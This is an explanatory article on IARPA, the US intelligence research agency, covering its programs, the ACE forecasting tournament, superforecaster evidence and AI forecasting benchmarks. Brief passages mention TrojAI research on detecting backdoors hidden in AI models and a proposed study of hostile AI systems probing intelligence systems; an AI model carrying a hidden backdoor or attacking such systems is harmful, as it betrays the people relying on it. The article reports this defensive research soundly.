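# IARPA: US intelligence research on forecasting and AI security

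## What is IARPA and how does it run research?

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is the research agency of the United States intelligence community, a group of 18 government organisations, including the CIA and the NSA, that collect and analyse intelligence. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the other organisations. IARPA does little research itself. It pays universities and companies to work on problems that the intelligence agencies have not solved, and the research teams publish most of their findings openly. IARPA has been a major funder of quantum computing and has also funded work on speech recognition, biometrics, neuroscience and human judgement.

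Two of IARPA's projects matter most for AI safety. In the first half of the 2010s, the agency ran ACE, a forecasting tournament that produced the research on "superforecasters". People who forecast AI's development have since borrowed the tournament's methods. IARPA later ran TrojAI, a research program on whether backdoors hidden in AI models can be detected and removed.

### Origins, budget and oversight

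IARPA descends from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, a military agency that the US government founded in 1958 to head off further technological surprises after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. In 1998 the Defense Department and the Director of Central Intelligence set up a small intelligence version, the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), at NSA headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. ARDA funded speculative work in data mining, video processing and quantum computing, and was later renamed the Disruptive Technology Office. ODNI authorised IARPA in 2006 and built it from that office and two others, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's National Technology Alliance and the CIA's Intelligence Technology Innovation Center. IARPA began operating on 1 October 2007.

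IARPA's founding director, Lisa Porter, served until 2012. Her successors were Peter Highnam (2012–2015), Jason Matheny (2015–2018), who later led the RAND Corporation, and Stacey Dixon. Dixon left in 2019 to become deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and Catherine Marsh replaced her (Strout, *Meet IARPA's new director*, 2019). Richard Muller came from the Energy Department's Quantum Systems Accelerator to become director in April 2024 (IARPA, 2024), and Russell Miller replaced him in December 2025.

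IARPA copied DARPA's method of setting ambitious technical goals, having teams compete, employing managers for limited terms and having results tested independently. But while DARPA works for the armed forces, IARPA works for intelligence analysts and collectors across many agencies, none of which it commands. Its two research offices correspond to these two groups. According to IARPA's *High-Risk High-Payoff Research*, the Office of Analysis tries to get more information from large and unreliable data, and the Office of Collection develops sensors and ways to reach previously inaccessible sources.

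Unlike DARPA, IARPA also does not publish its budget. The government discloses only a total for the National Intelligence Program, which was $81.9 billion in the fiscal year 2027 request. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the detailed amounts are in a classified annex available to senators, the appropriations committees and the president. A former official told the New York Times that ARDA was spending about $100 million a year in 2003, and press reports in 2016 put a single IARPA brain-mapping program at the same sum. With only fragments like these, outsiders cannot work out what a given IARPA finding cost or whether a rival approach would have been cheaper. Oversight therefore rests mainly with the congressional intelligence committees, which authorise the money and can order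 specific research.

### How a program runs

A program begins when a program manager, a government employee on a limited term, picks a problem and defines in numbers what would count as progress. For example, speech recognition in the early 2010s needed large amounts of transcribed speech, which existed for only a few languages, but intelligence agencies had recordings in many others. The manager of a 2010s program called Babel asked for systems that could find a spoken keyword in recordings of almost any language after training on little material.

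IARPA then invited bids and gave contracts to several teams of universities and companies, which it calls performers. Every team received the same training recordings. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, scored each system on recordings that its builders had never heard. It also set a yearly test in a "surprise language", such as Vietnamese in 2013. The teams found out which language it would be only shortly beforehand.

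The unseen data is the important part of this design. A team that can look at the test data will tune its system to it, sometimes without meaning to, and an intelligence agency then can't learn much from the score about how the system will work on next month's recordings. Independent testers also have no stake in a good result. At the end of each phase, IARPA compares the scores with the targets it set at the start and can drop the teams that fall short. The remaining teams go on to a harder phase, and IARPA helps other intelligence organisations adopt what works. The drawback is that teams will aim their work at whatever measure the program rewards, so a great deal depends on how well the manager chose it.

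IARPA also runs prize challenges. Anyone may enter, and the agency pays for results instead of effort. Matheny, as director, said he wanted to reach people who might be working on a data-science project in their basement and would never bid for a government contract. A challenge is quicker and cheaper than a program, but it gives entrants no steady funding, so it suits only problems that a small team can work on with data that is already available.

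### Two scores

Much of the evidence on IARPA's forecasting and AI security work comes down to two measures, the Brier score and the ROC-AUC.

The Brier score grades probability forecasts. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, and so a 30% chance of not happening, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if the event happens and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 100% for something that does not happen scores 2, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5 on every yes-or-no question. Some studies count only one of the two outcomes, which halves all these numbers, so comparing scores across studies requires checking which form each one used.

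Because the score squares errors, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Exaggerating to 90% would give a better score if the event happens (0.02) but a much worse one if it doesn't (1.62), so the expected score worsens to 0.50. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because luck dominates the result on one question. Differences between forecasters become informative over dozens of questions, and only if they all answered the same ones, since some questions are far easier than others.

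ROC-AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a detector separates bad cases from good ones. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose a detector scores three backdoored AI models 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine possible pairs of a backdoored model and a clean one, the detector ranks eight correctly, missing only the pair where the backdoored model scores 0.4 and the clean one 0.6. The ROC-AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

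ROC-AUC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't tell a user where to draw the line between "suspicious" and "safe" or how rare bad cases are. Suppose a detector achieves the respectable result of catching 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, a user who screens a thousand models should expect about a hundred false alarms for each backdoor found. Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of bad models than the world does, and a detector with a high ROC-AUC on such a set may still raise too many false alarms for an agency to keep using it.

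### The AI portfolio

IARPA's AI programs fall into a few groups by purpose. The speech and translation group includes Babel; MATERIAL, which let English speakers search documents in languages they could not read; and BETTER, which extracted events from text in several languages to suit a particular analyst's needs. In face and video recognition, Janus worked on recognising faces in uncontrolled photographs and video, DIVA on spotting activities in security-camera footage, and BRIAR on identifying people from long distances and steep angles. MICrONS mapped a cubic millimetre of brain tissue in the hope of using its design to improve machine learning. All of these except BRIAR have ended.

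Other programs focused on how analysts reason. CREATE, also finished, tested whether crowdsourcing and structured techniques improve reasoning. Its successor, REASON, aims to produce software that points analysts to missing evidence and weak arguments in their drafts. The AI security and privacy group includes TrojAI and SAILS, both finished. SAILS aimed to stop attackers from extracting private training data from a model. HIATUS works on ways to identify who wrote a text from its style and to disguise that style, and BENGAL studies biases and vulnerabilities in large language models. BRIAR, REASON, HIATUS and BENGAL all began in the 2020s, and IARPA planned each to last a few years, so they are at or near the end of their original schedules.

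Civil liberties groups have objected to the recognition programs. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained government records on Janus through a lawsuit and argued, when they became public in 2023, that such research could allow people to be identified and tracked in public without their knowledge. Similar concerns arose in the mid-2000s, before IARPA existed, when reporters suggested that ARDA was carrying on parts of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project that Congress had strongly opposed. IARPA responds that it has no operational role. It funds research and passes the results to other agencies, which must follow their own legal and privacy rules when they use them. This fairly describes who operates the technology, but it does not address the critics' main point that a working capability is hard to restrict to the uses its funder intended.

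### The agency in late 2026

That answer depends on the distance between research and use, which ODNI policy now aims to shorten. According to ODNI's *ICYMI* (2025), Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, unveiled a reorganisation called "ODNI 2.0" in August 2025. In its one item about IARPA, ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the launch reports that Gabbard directed the agency to invest in solutions to "near-term gaps and problems" in place of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". The plan also closed the Strategic Futures Group, ODNI's long-range forecasting unit, which Gabbard accused of pushing a partisan agenda.

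ODNI, which houses IARPA, has also shrunk. Nextgov's *US spy chief announces plans to shrink ODNI* (2025) put the workforce at about 1,500 in mid-August 2025, with some 200 more people due to leave, a cut of about 35% since January. ODNI has since claimed a 40% cut. The cuts resumed in 2026 under Bill Pulte, the acting director, who announced a third round on 10 July, according to The Straits Times' *US acting spy chief announces new round of staff reductions* (2026). By 28 July he had reached a fifth, "near final" round and spoke of a 30% reduction, as DiMolfetta reported in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026). Pulte did not say how many employees the latest round affected, and its effect on IARPA's staff is unclear.

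Miller's priorities follow Gabbard's instruction. IARPA's *Leadership* lists advanced sensing, microelectronics, commercial space and open-source intelligence among them, and describes his aim as delivering capabilities "at speed". Jack Cooper, a former IARPA program manager, became his deputy in August 2026. IARPA now belongs to ODNI's Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology, which has spent the past year trying to give intelligence agencies easier access to private-sector technology.

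The first large product of the new approach is a set of five AI programs under a framework called the Emerging Technology Accelerator. IARPA (2026) introduced them to more than 550 registrants at an event in Maryland in January, and IARPA (2026) opened them to bidders on 29 April. Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, describes what each is for:

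| Program | Purpose |
|---|---|
| ARCADE | An AI assistant that helps engineers choose components and design circuits |
| COSMIC | An AI agent that answers intelligence questions from commercial satellite and open-source location data |
| DECIPHER | Detecting and interpreting slang, jargon and coded language as it changes |
| LocUS | Working out where someone filmed a video from its sounds and images |
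| MOVES | Assessing neurological conditions remotely, from video |

None of the five is about forecasting or the security of AI models. MOVES and LocUS will probably draw the same objections as Janus, since both extract information about people or places from footage, and the people filmed may not know it is being analyzed.

IARPA is also using a different kind of contract, the "other transaction" agreement, which is meant to speed up awards and attract firms that rarely work for the government. According to Smith, a prototype project qualifies if a non-traditional contractor or non-profit research institution plays a significant role, if all significant team members outside government are small businesses or non-traditional contractors, or if at least a third of the cost is covered by non-federal sources.

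Companies, academics and individual developers can submit products or ideas to IARPA's Solutions Marketplace. IARPA assesses them, and any intelligence agency can browse the approved entries and move towards a contract without starting a new procurement. Edwards (2026), in *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement*, reported its launch on 20 July, and IARPA (2026) announced it formally on 31 July. According to Host (2026), in *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition*, submissions stay open until 31 July 2027, and one entry can lead to awards from several agencies. Host puts cyber and AI security first among the marketplace's main features.

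IARPA is still interested in AI security but has changed what it does about it. A marketplace is a sensible way to buy a tool that already exists but a poor way to find out whether a whole class of tools works, because vetting one vendor's submission is a weaker check than scoring rival systems for years on data that none of them has seen. ACE and TrojAI both began as long-term concepts whose relevance nobody could vouch for in advance. Under the current instructions, a manager would find it harder to make the case for another program like ACE, although IARPA still advertises "high-risk/high-payoff research" on its website and the new programs do include research.

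Congress may still give IARPA two AI research tasks, under the intelligence authorisation bill that the Senate committee sent forward on 5 August 2026. The agency would study how the intelligence community's own use of AI could lead to accidental escalation with foreign countries, partly by simulating scenarios such as automated image classification or decisions made too fast for anyone to verify. It would also use sandbox demonstrations with frontier models to study what happens when hostile AI systems interact directly with American intelligence systems. The committee evidently expects IARPA to survive the reorganisation, since the same bill would abolish another technology office, the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit. IARPA would have to begin within 90 days of enactment and brief Congress within 180, and both tasks depend on Congress providing the money.

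## What did the ACE forecasting tournament show?

DARPA planned a Policy Analysis Market in which traders could bet on political events in the Middle East, hoping that the prices would show what informed people expected. In July 2003 two US senators denounced it as a betting parlour for terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it within a day. IARPA returned to the underlying idea in 2010 with Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a five-year program on how best to combine many people's judgements into one forecast. Jason Matheny, who later became IARPA's director, managed the program. Its target was to beat the plain average of a control group's forecasts by more than 50%.

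### The design and the rivals

Five teams of academics and companies competed from September 2011. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) explains that each team recruited its own volunteers and built its own website, but all forecast the same events. The intelligence agencies supplied at least 100 questions a year, each with a deadline and an outcome that outsiders could check. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average. Every day each team sent its current probabilities to an independent evaluator, who calculated the Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Daily scoring rewarded speed, because a team that reached the right answer in the first week earned good scores from then until the question closed.

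The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was one of the five teams. Tetlock had already collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 political experts and found that the experts struggled to beat simple statistical models. George Mason University's team, DAGGRE, ran a combinatorial prediction market. Traders could bet on how one event would change the chance of another, and each trade automatically updated the related questions. The company Applied Research Associates led another team, and Tetlock also names the University of Michigan and MIT among the competitors.

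Four of the five teams had trouble finding and keeping enough forecasters, according to the government's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*. The work took about an hour a week and paid little. The Good Judgment Project began with 2,246 people and gave those who answered enough questions $150 in the first year, regardless of their accuracy. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 64% had some postgraduate training and 83% were men, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

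After two years, the project had improved on the control group by more than the other four teams combined. IARPA then stopped funding the other teams, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, and some of their forecasters joined the project. The decision made sense for an agency looking for the best method, but it left the last two years without an outside competitor. The losing teams had also made useful discoveries, including a way to tell forecasters who contribute to a group's accuracy from those who free ride.

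### How large was the victory?

Published figures for the winning margin range from "over 50%" to 78%. They appear to describe percentage reductions in the Brier score, so a 60% improvement would turn a score of 0.40 into 0.16. Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the year and the baseline:

| Margin | Compared with | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Official control group | Year 1 |
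| 78% | Official control group | Year 2 |
| About 70% | Official benchmark | After two years |
| More than 70% | "State-of-the-art" forecasts | By the program's end |
| 60% | The project's own untrained forecasters working alone | First two years |

The first two figures are Tetlock's, as quoted in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). They average 69%, which fits the government's "about 70%". The last row comes from *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) and compares the project's best algorithms with a group inside its own experiment. Longterm Wiki repeats the "over 50%" figure from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. That figure may only mean that the team passed IARPA's target.

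The margin over the rival teams is a harder test, because they too were trying to improve on a plain average. Tetlock and colleagues put it at 40%, while Good Judgment has since given a range of 35% to 72% across the four teams. These figures still compare whole operations, so a team that recruits more and keener volunteers has an advantage before it applies any method.

Tetlock and colleagues also report that the project's best algorithms gave more than a 50% chance to what eventually happened in 86.2% of their daily forecasts. The comparable figure for the average individual was 75%, and chance would have given 47%. This measure is easy to understand but crude. A correct forecast of 51% counts as much as one of 99%, and the last days of a question, when the answer may be obvious, count as much as the first.

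### Training, teams and superforecasters

The project's most reliable evidence comes from experiments it ran inside the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or with others.

The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from a comparison class by checking how often similar events have happened, then to average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the experiment. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10% better than the control group's in the first year, and 12%, 6% and 7% better in the next three. An alternative first-year course on imagining scenarios did about as well, with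 scores 11% better than the control group's.

The effect is small but well supported, since random assignment makes it unlikely that trained people were better to begin with. But Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions. Training slightly reduced how many questions people attempted in the first year, so this filter may have removed different kinds of people from the trained and untrained groups. It is also unclear which part of the course worked. Forecasters who said they had used comparison classes were more accurate, but they may have used them mostly on questions where history gave an easy answer.

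In the experiment on teams, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some discussed the questions in online groups of up to 25. People who could see others' forecasts did better than those who couldn't, and those who also discussed their reasons did best. Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from teams or prediction markets at roughly 10% over working alone. Team members also received extra advice on how to work together, so the effect is not due to discussion alone. The significance tests treated team members as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is, but the project found the same advantage in all four years.

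At the end of the first year the project took its 60 most accurate forecasters, about the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. Mellers and colleagues give these average Brier scores for the second year, according to when in a question's life people made the forecast:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
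| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as people working alone were in the last week. The table also suggests that training adds little for people already in teams. This is one reason the separate percentages for each cause cannot be added up.

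Nobody randomly assigned people to be superforecasters, so the experiment does not show how much of their accuracy came from talent and how much from good teammates, a flattering title or hard work. They did work harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy in the project. But they already led in the first week, before there was much to update on, which suggests that effort was not the whole explanation.

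Forecasters' skill persisted. According to Kokotajlo, the correlation between their accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters did not fall back towards the average in either of the two years after the first, as they should have if the first year's ranking had been mostly luck. This is good evidence against pure luck, but they had moved into better teams in the meantime, which could have hidden some decline. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how well the same people would have done without the superforecaster label.

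Stable personal traits also predicted accuracy. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of 743 forecasters by Tetlock and his co-authors, found that the better forecasters scored higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

### Weighting and extremizing

The largest gain came from the aggregation algorithm, which Tetlock and colleagues credit with a 35% improvement over a plain average of the forecasts. They could measure this without random assignment by combining the same forecasts both ways and comparing the results.

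Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe the rule. It gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with a record of accuracy or effort. It then averaged the forecasts on a scale of log odds and "extremized" the result, usually by moving it closer to 0 or 1. In its simplest form, extremizing turns an average probability p into

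p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where the researchers estimate the exponent a from past questions. If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is 2, an average of 0.70 becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. If the event then happens, the Brier score falls from 0.18 to about 0.05.

The reason for doing this is that each forecaster usually has only part of the evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each then finds an independent clue that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both clues should estimate 84.5%, which is what the formula gives with a = 2. If the two people had instead read the same newspaper article, there would be only one clue, and 70% would be right.

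Extremizing therefore hurts accuracy when forecasters share most of their information or are already overconfident. In the example above, if the event does not happen, the score worsens from 0.98 to about 1.43. Extremizing improves the average score only if events with an average forecast of 70% happen more than about 77% of the time. When the average forecast is already overconfident, the best exponent is below 1, which moves the forecast back towards 50%. Superforecasters, who shared information constantly, gained little from aggregation algorithms.

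Extremizing also increases the penalty for surprises. One question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian or a member of government forces by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the historical rate, and went lower as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Extremizing with a = 2 turns a forecast of 20% into about 6%, which raises the score from 1.28 to 1.77 if the event happens. A method can score badly on such questions and still have the best average over hundreds of questions, but an agency that cares most about rare disasters should not judge it by its average score alone.

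### Did superforecasters beat analysts with classified data?

The best-known claim about ACE is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. It comes from a Washington Post column of 1 November 2013 by David Ignatius, who cited an unnamed participant in the project. He wrote that the top forecasters did "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts", but did not publish the data. Tetlock later wrote that he would make "a big reputational bet" that superforecasters had won every year in which a comparison was possible, but he did not publish the comparison either.

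The best public evidence is a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, with Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten. The study compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014 with those of the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts traded on a classified network. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. Members of the project's team later cited the study as showing that superforecasters had beaten analysts by roughly 30%.

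The study did not show that. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment have explained that the winning method combined forecasts from regular forecasters and superforecasters, and that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. Ignatius also could not have used the study's full results, because fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when he wrote.

The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The analysts used a market with little trading, while the project asked people directly for probabilities, then weighted and extremized the answers. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, point out that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market in the study. The unweighted average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts' market. Their review at first repeated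 the claim that superforecasters had won, and they corrected it after a reader challenged them.

Most of the 34.7% therefore seems to come from better aggregation. Testing whether the forecasters themselves were better would require asking analysts for probabilities and combining them with the same algorithm. Good Judgment replies that a market of superforecasters did about as well as the winning algorithm the following year, which would imply that superforecasters could also have beaten the analysts' market. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because it combines results from different years and different sets of questions.

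The study is strong evidence that an agency can get good forecasts cheaply from outsiders, but weak evidence about the value of secret intelligence or expertise. Even a draw would be remarkable if the analysts had used classified material and the outsiders had only public news. But that material may not have helped on these questions, and the analysts may not have looked for it. They also chose which questions to answer, so a specialist on East Africa may have been casually guessing the price of the rouble. Leech and Yagudin found few direct comparisons in other fields. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

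Researchers also disagree about whether the analysts' market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared it with 41 reports and found the market more accurate. Because the reports used words instead of numbers, five other analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*, objected that these estimates closely followed the readers' own opinions, so the reports looked more accurate when the reader was a better forecaster. Mandel also suggests that the market's participants, who were volunteers, may have been better than average at forecasting.

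### What the agencies adopted

IARPA and an ODNI office responsible for analytic standards had started the internal market in 2010. Over its life, about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it, trading points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the National Intelligence Council, which writes the community's most authoritative assessments, took responsibility for the market but later handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside the agency's research mission, and funding ended in 2020. One person interviewed for the paper estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports in that time.

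ACE's own methods had even less effect on reporting. The agencies circulated the project's training course to analysts, but when Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, none knew of any attempt to include forecasts from prediction polls in finished intelligence.

Sixty percent of the interviewees attributed this to bureaucratic politics. Analysts who had built careers on expertise gained nothing from a system that gave a junior colleague's forecast equal weight, and some feared that managers would use their scores against them. Fifty-six percent mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and 48% said that people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% blamed difficulty of use or a lack of transparency. These percentages are rough because the researchers mostly approached people with ties to forecasting projects and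 inferred the obstacles from answers to a question about how future projects could survive beyond the research stage. Still, the market's history fits these findings, since it had thousands of users and evidence of accuracy but no agency responsible for keeping it running.

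## Do the methods carry over to machines and to questions about AI?

ACE tested people on political and economic questions that stayed open for a few months. IARPA then tried to get similar accuracy with more help from computers. Forecasters outside government have since applied the methods of ACE's tournament to questions about AI, sometimes looking decades ahead.

### IARPA's experiments with machines

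EMBERS, a system from IARPA's Open Source Indicators program, needed no human forecasters. From November 2012 it used tweets, news, blogs and economic data to forecast protests and strikes in ten Latin American countries. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, evaluated the forecasts independently. According to *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014), the system beat forecasts based only on how often unrest usually occurs, and it forecast the rise and fall of Brazil's protests in June 2013. The comparison with usual rates matters because these countries had hundreds of such events a month, so it was easy to predict that some protest would happen. *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) describes events the system missed and assesses rare and surprising events separately from routine ones.

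The Hybrid Forecasting Competition again used human forecasters, alongside statistical models. According to IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, it ended in May 2020 after nearly three years, and its main teams came from the company Raytheon BBN and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. The university's system, SAGE, let people see statistical forecasts and then combined these with the people's own forecasts into a single forecast. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes SAGE's main trial, which ran from April to November 2019 and covered 398 questions, including one on the price of petrol in Nairobi that November.

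An earlier trial, in 2018, used volunteers as well as paid workers (Beger and Ward, 2018, *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*). In 2019 all the forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, and the most accurate could win up to $200 in prizes. The SAGE team randomly assigned its 547 forecasters to three versions of its website. IARPA's evaluators ran a control group of 538 people from the same pool on a different website.

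| Group | What forecasters saw | People | Average score | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The question, with no charts or models | 538 | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| B | News and charts of past data | 190 | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| C | The same, plus a statistical forecast | 158 | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| D | The same, with models they could choose and adjust | 199 | 0.002 | −0.508 |

These are Brier scores rescaled so that 0 is average for a question and lower is better. Charts and statistical forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions. None of the three SAGE groups beat the control group on average. Group C did best at the 25th percentile. Benjamin and colleagues take this to mean that a statistical forecast helps skilled people, who know when to ignore it. Group D's extra controls made little difference because people rarely used them.

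SAGE's gain therefore came from combining forecasts. The system weighted people's forecasts much as ACE's winning algorithm had, but it used only the most recent 40% on each question and gave extra weight to people who wrote detailed reasons. It then added the statistical forecast, which counted as much as eight average forecasters on questions with a clear data series and as much as four on other questions.

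The best official version scored 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the best control method, which is the 10% improvement that IARPA lists among the program's accomplishments. Statistical models contributed little of it directly. When Benjamin and colleagues re-ran the combination in stages, applying SAGE's algorithm to the control group's forecasts produced about 31% of the gain. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's users raised this to 97%, and adding the statistical models produced the remaining 3%.

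The middle step is hard to interpret. SAGE's users had seen charts and models, which may have improved their forecasts, but adding those users also doubled the size of the crowd, from 538 people in the control method to 1,085 in the best version of SAGE. In a separate analysis of questions with a strong statistical model, groups who could see model forecasts had combined scores 6% better than groups who couldn't. Adding the models at the end gave another 2 to 3 percentage points. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

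The trial also showed that ACE's methods needed adjusting for a new crowd. SAGE's best algorithm differed from the control's mainly in extremizing less. Early in the season it moved the combined forecast towards the middle, and by the end it extremized only lightly.

The stronger case for the hybrid system is that it can work with fewer forecasters. A simple average of two standard statistical methods beat the average person and came close to the best combination of human forecasts. It also failed on different questions from the people, so it added independent information. When the researchers deleted forecasters at random, to imitate a small crowd spread over many questions, including the statistical forecasts prevented much of the loss in accuracy. An agency with thousands of questions and few forecasters would benefit most. But most of the models' worst forecasts came from faulty or unsuitable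 data series.

Good Judgment says that 100 superforecasters outperformed hybrid systems that combined machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people. The claim appears in a copy of the company's track record in Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record*, which gives no margin or scores. It is plausible, since ACE's superforecasters led ordinary forecasters by much more than 10%, and USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020) describes SAGE's forecasters as non-experts. But Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The claim also compares a selected elite with paid workers, so it does not show that the machine learning was useless, and superforecasters with the same models might have done better still.

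IARPA also opened the problem to the public in its 2018 Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge, in which a team from Johns Hopkins APL beat 16 others on 165 questions. HeroX's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge* reserved the top bonus for a winner that beat both a benchmark built on ACE's methods and the best hybrid system. The APL team did not win that bonus, but the second-placed team won a smaller one with the same two conditions.

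Another program, FOCUS, studied counterfactual forecasts, such as how history would have gone if a leader had acted differently. Nobody can re-run history to check such answers, so IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

### Language models against superforecasters

SAGE's statistical models worked well only on questions tied to a data series, which made up less than half of its questions. Large language models can attempt any question, including one about a coup or a resignation. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, continually tests them on new questions. Some are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and conflict counts, and others are "market" questions, taken from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The models cannot have memorised the answers, because the answers do not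 exist when the forecasts are made.

ForecastBench's Brier scores count only one of the two outcomes, so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The scores are adjusted for difficulty because the superforecasters and the newest models have answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 points, or roughly a year of AI progress. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters were still well ahead on market questions in April 2026, scoring about 0.039 to the best AI's 0.059.

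By July the gap had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in May AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions. A system from the company Cassi AI then became the first to rank above them on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Overall, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters.

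That phrase means that the data cannot rule out equal accuracy. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, which is consistent with equal accuracy but also with a modest lead for either side. The human forecasts are also old, since the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the result. The company points out that the superforecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and updated little, although ACE had found that teamwork and updating improve accuracy. It also argues that some of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data look-ups. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company adds an objection from a respondent to an expert survey, who argued that if several AI systems are tested every two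 weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance.

The company's most serious complaint is that models copy market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price and none demonstrably beat it. A model that repeats a good price will score well but is no use to an intelligence agency whose question has no market. The Financial Times compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market, while superforecasters have consistently beaten it. The Federal Reserve decides on rates eight times a year, so the sample is small.

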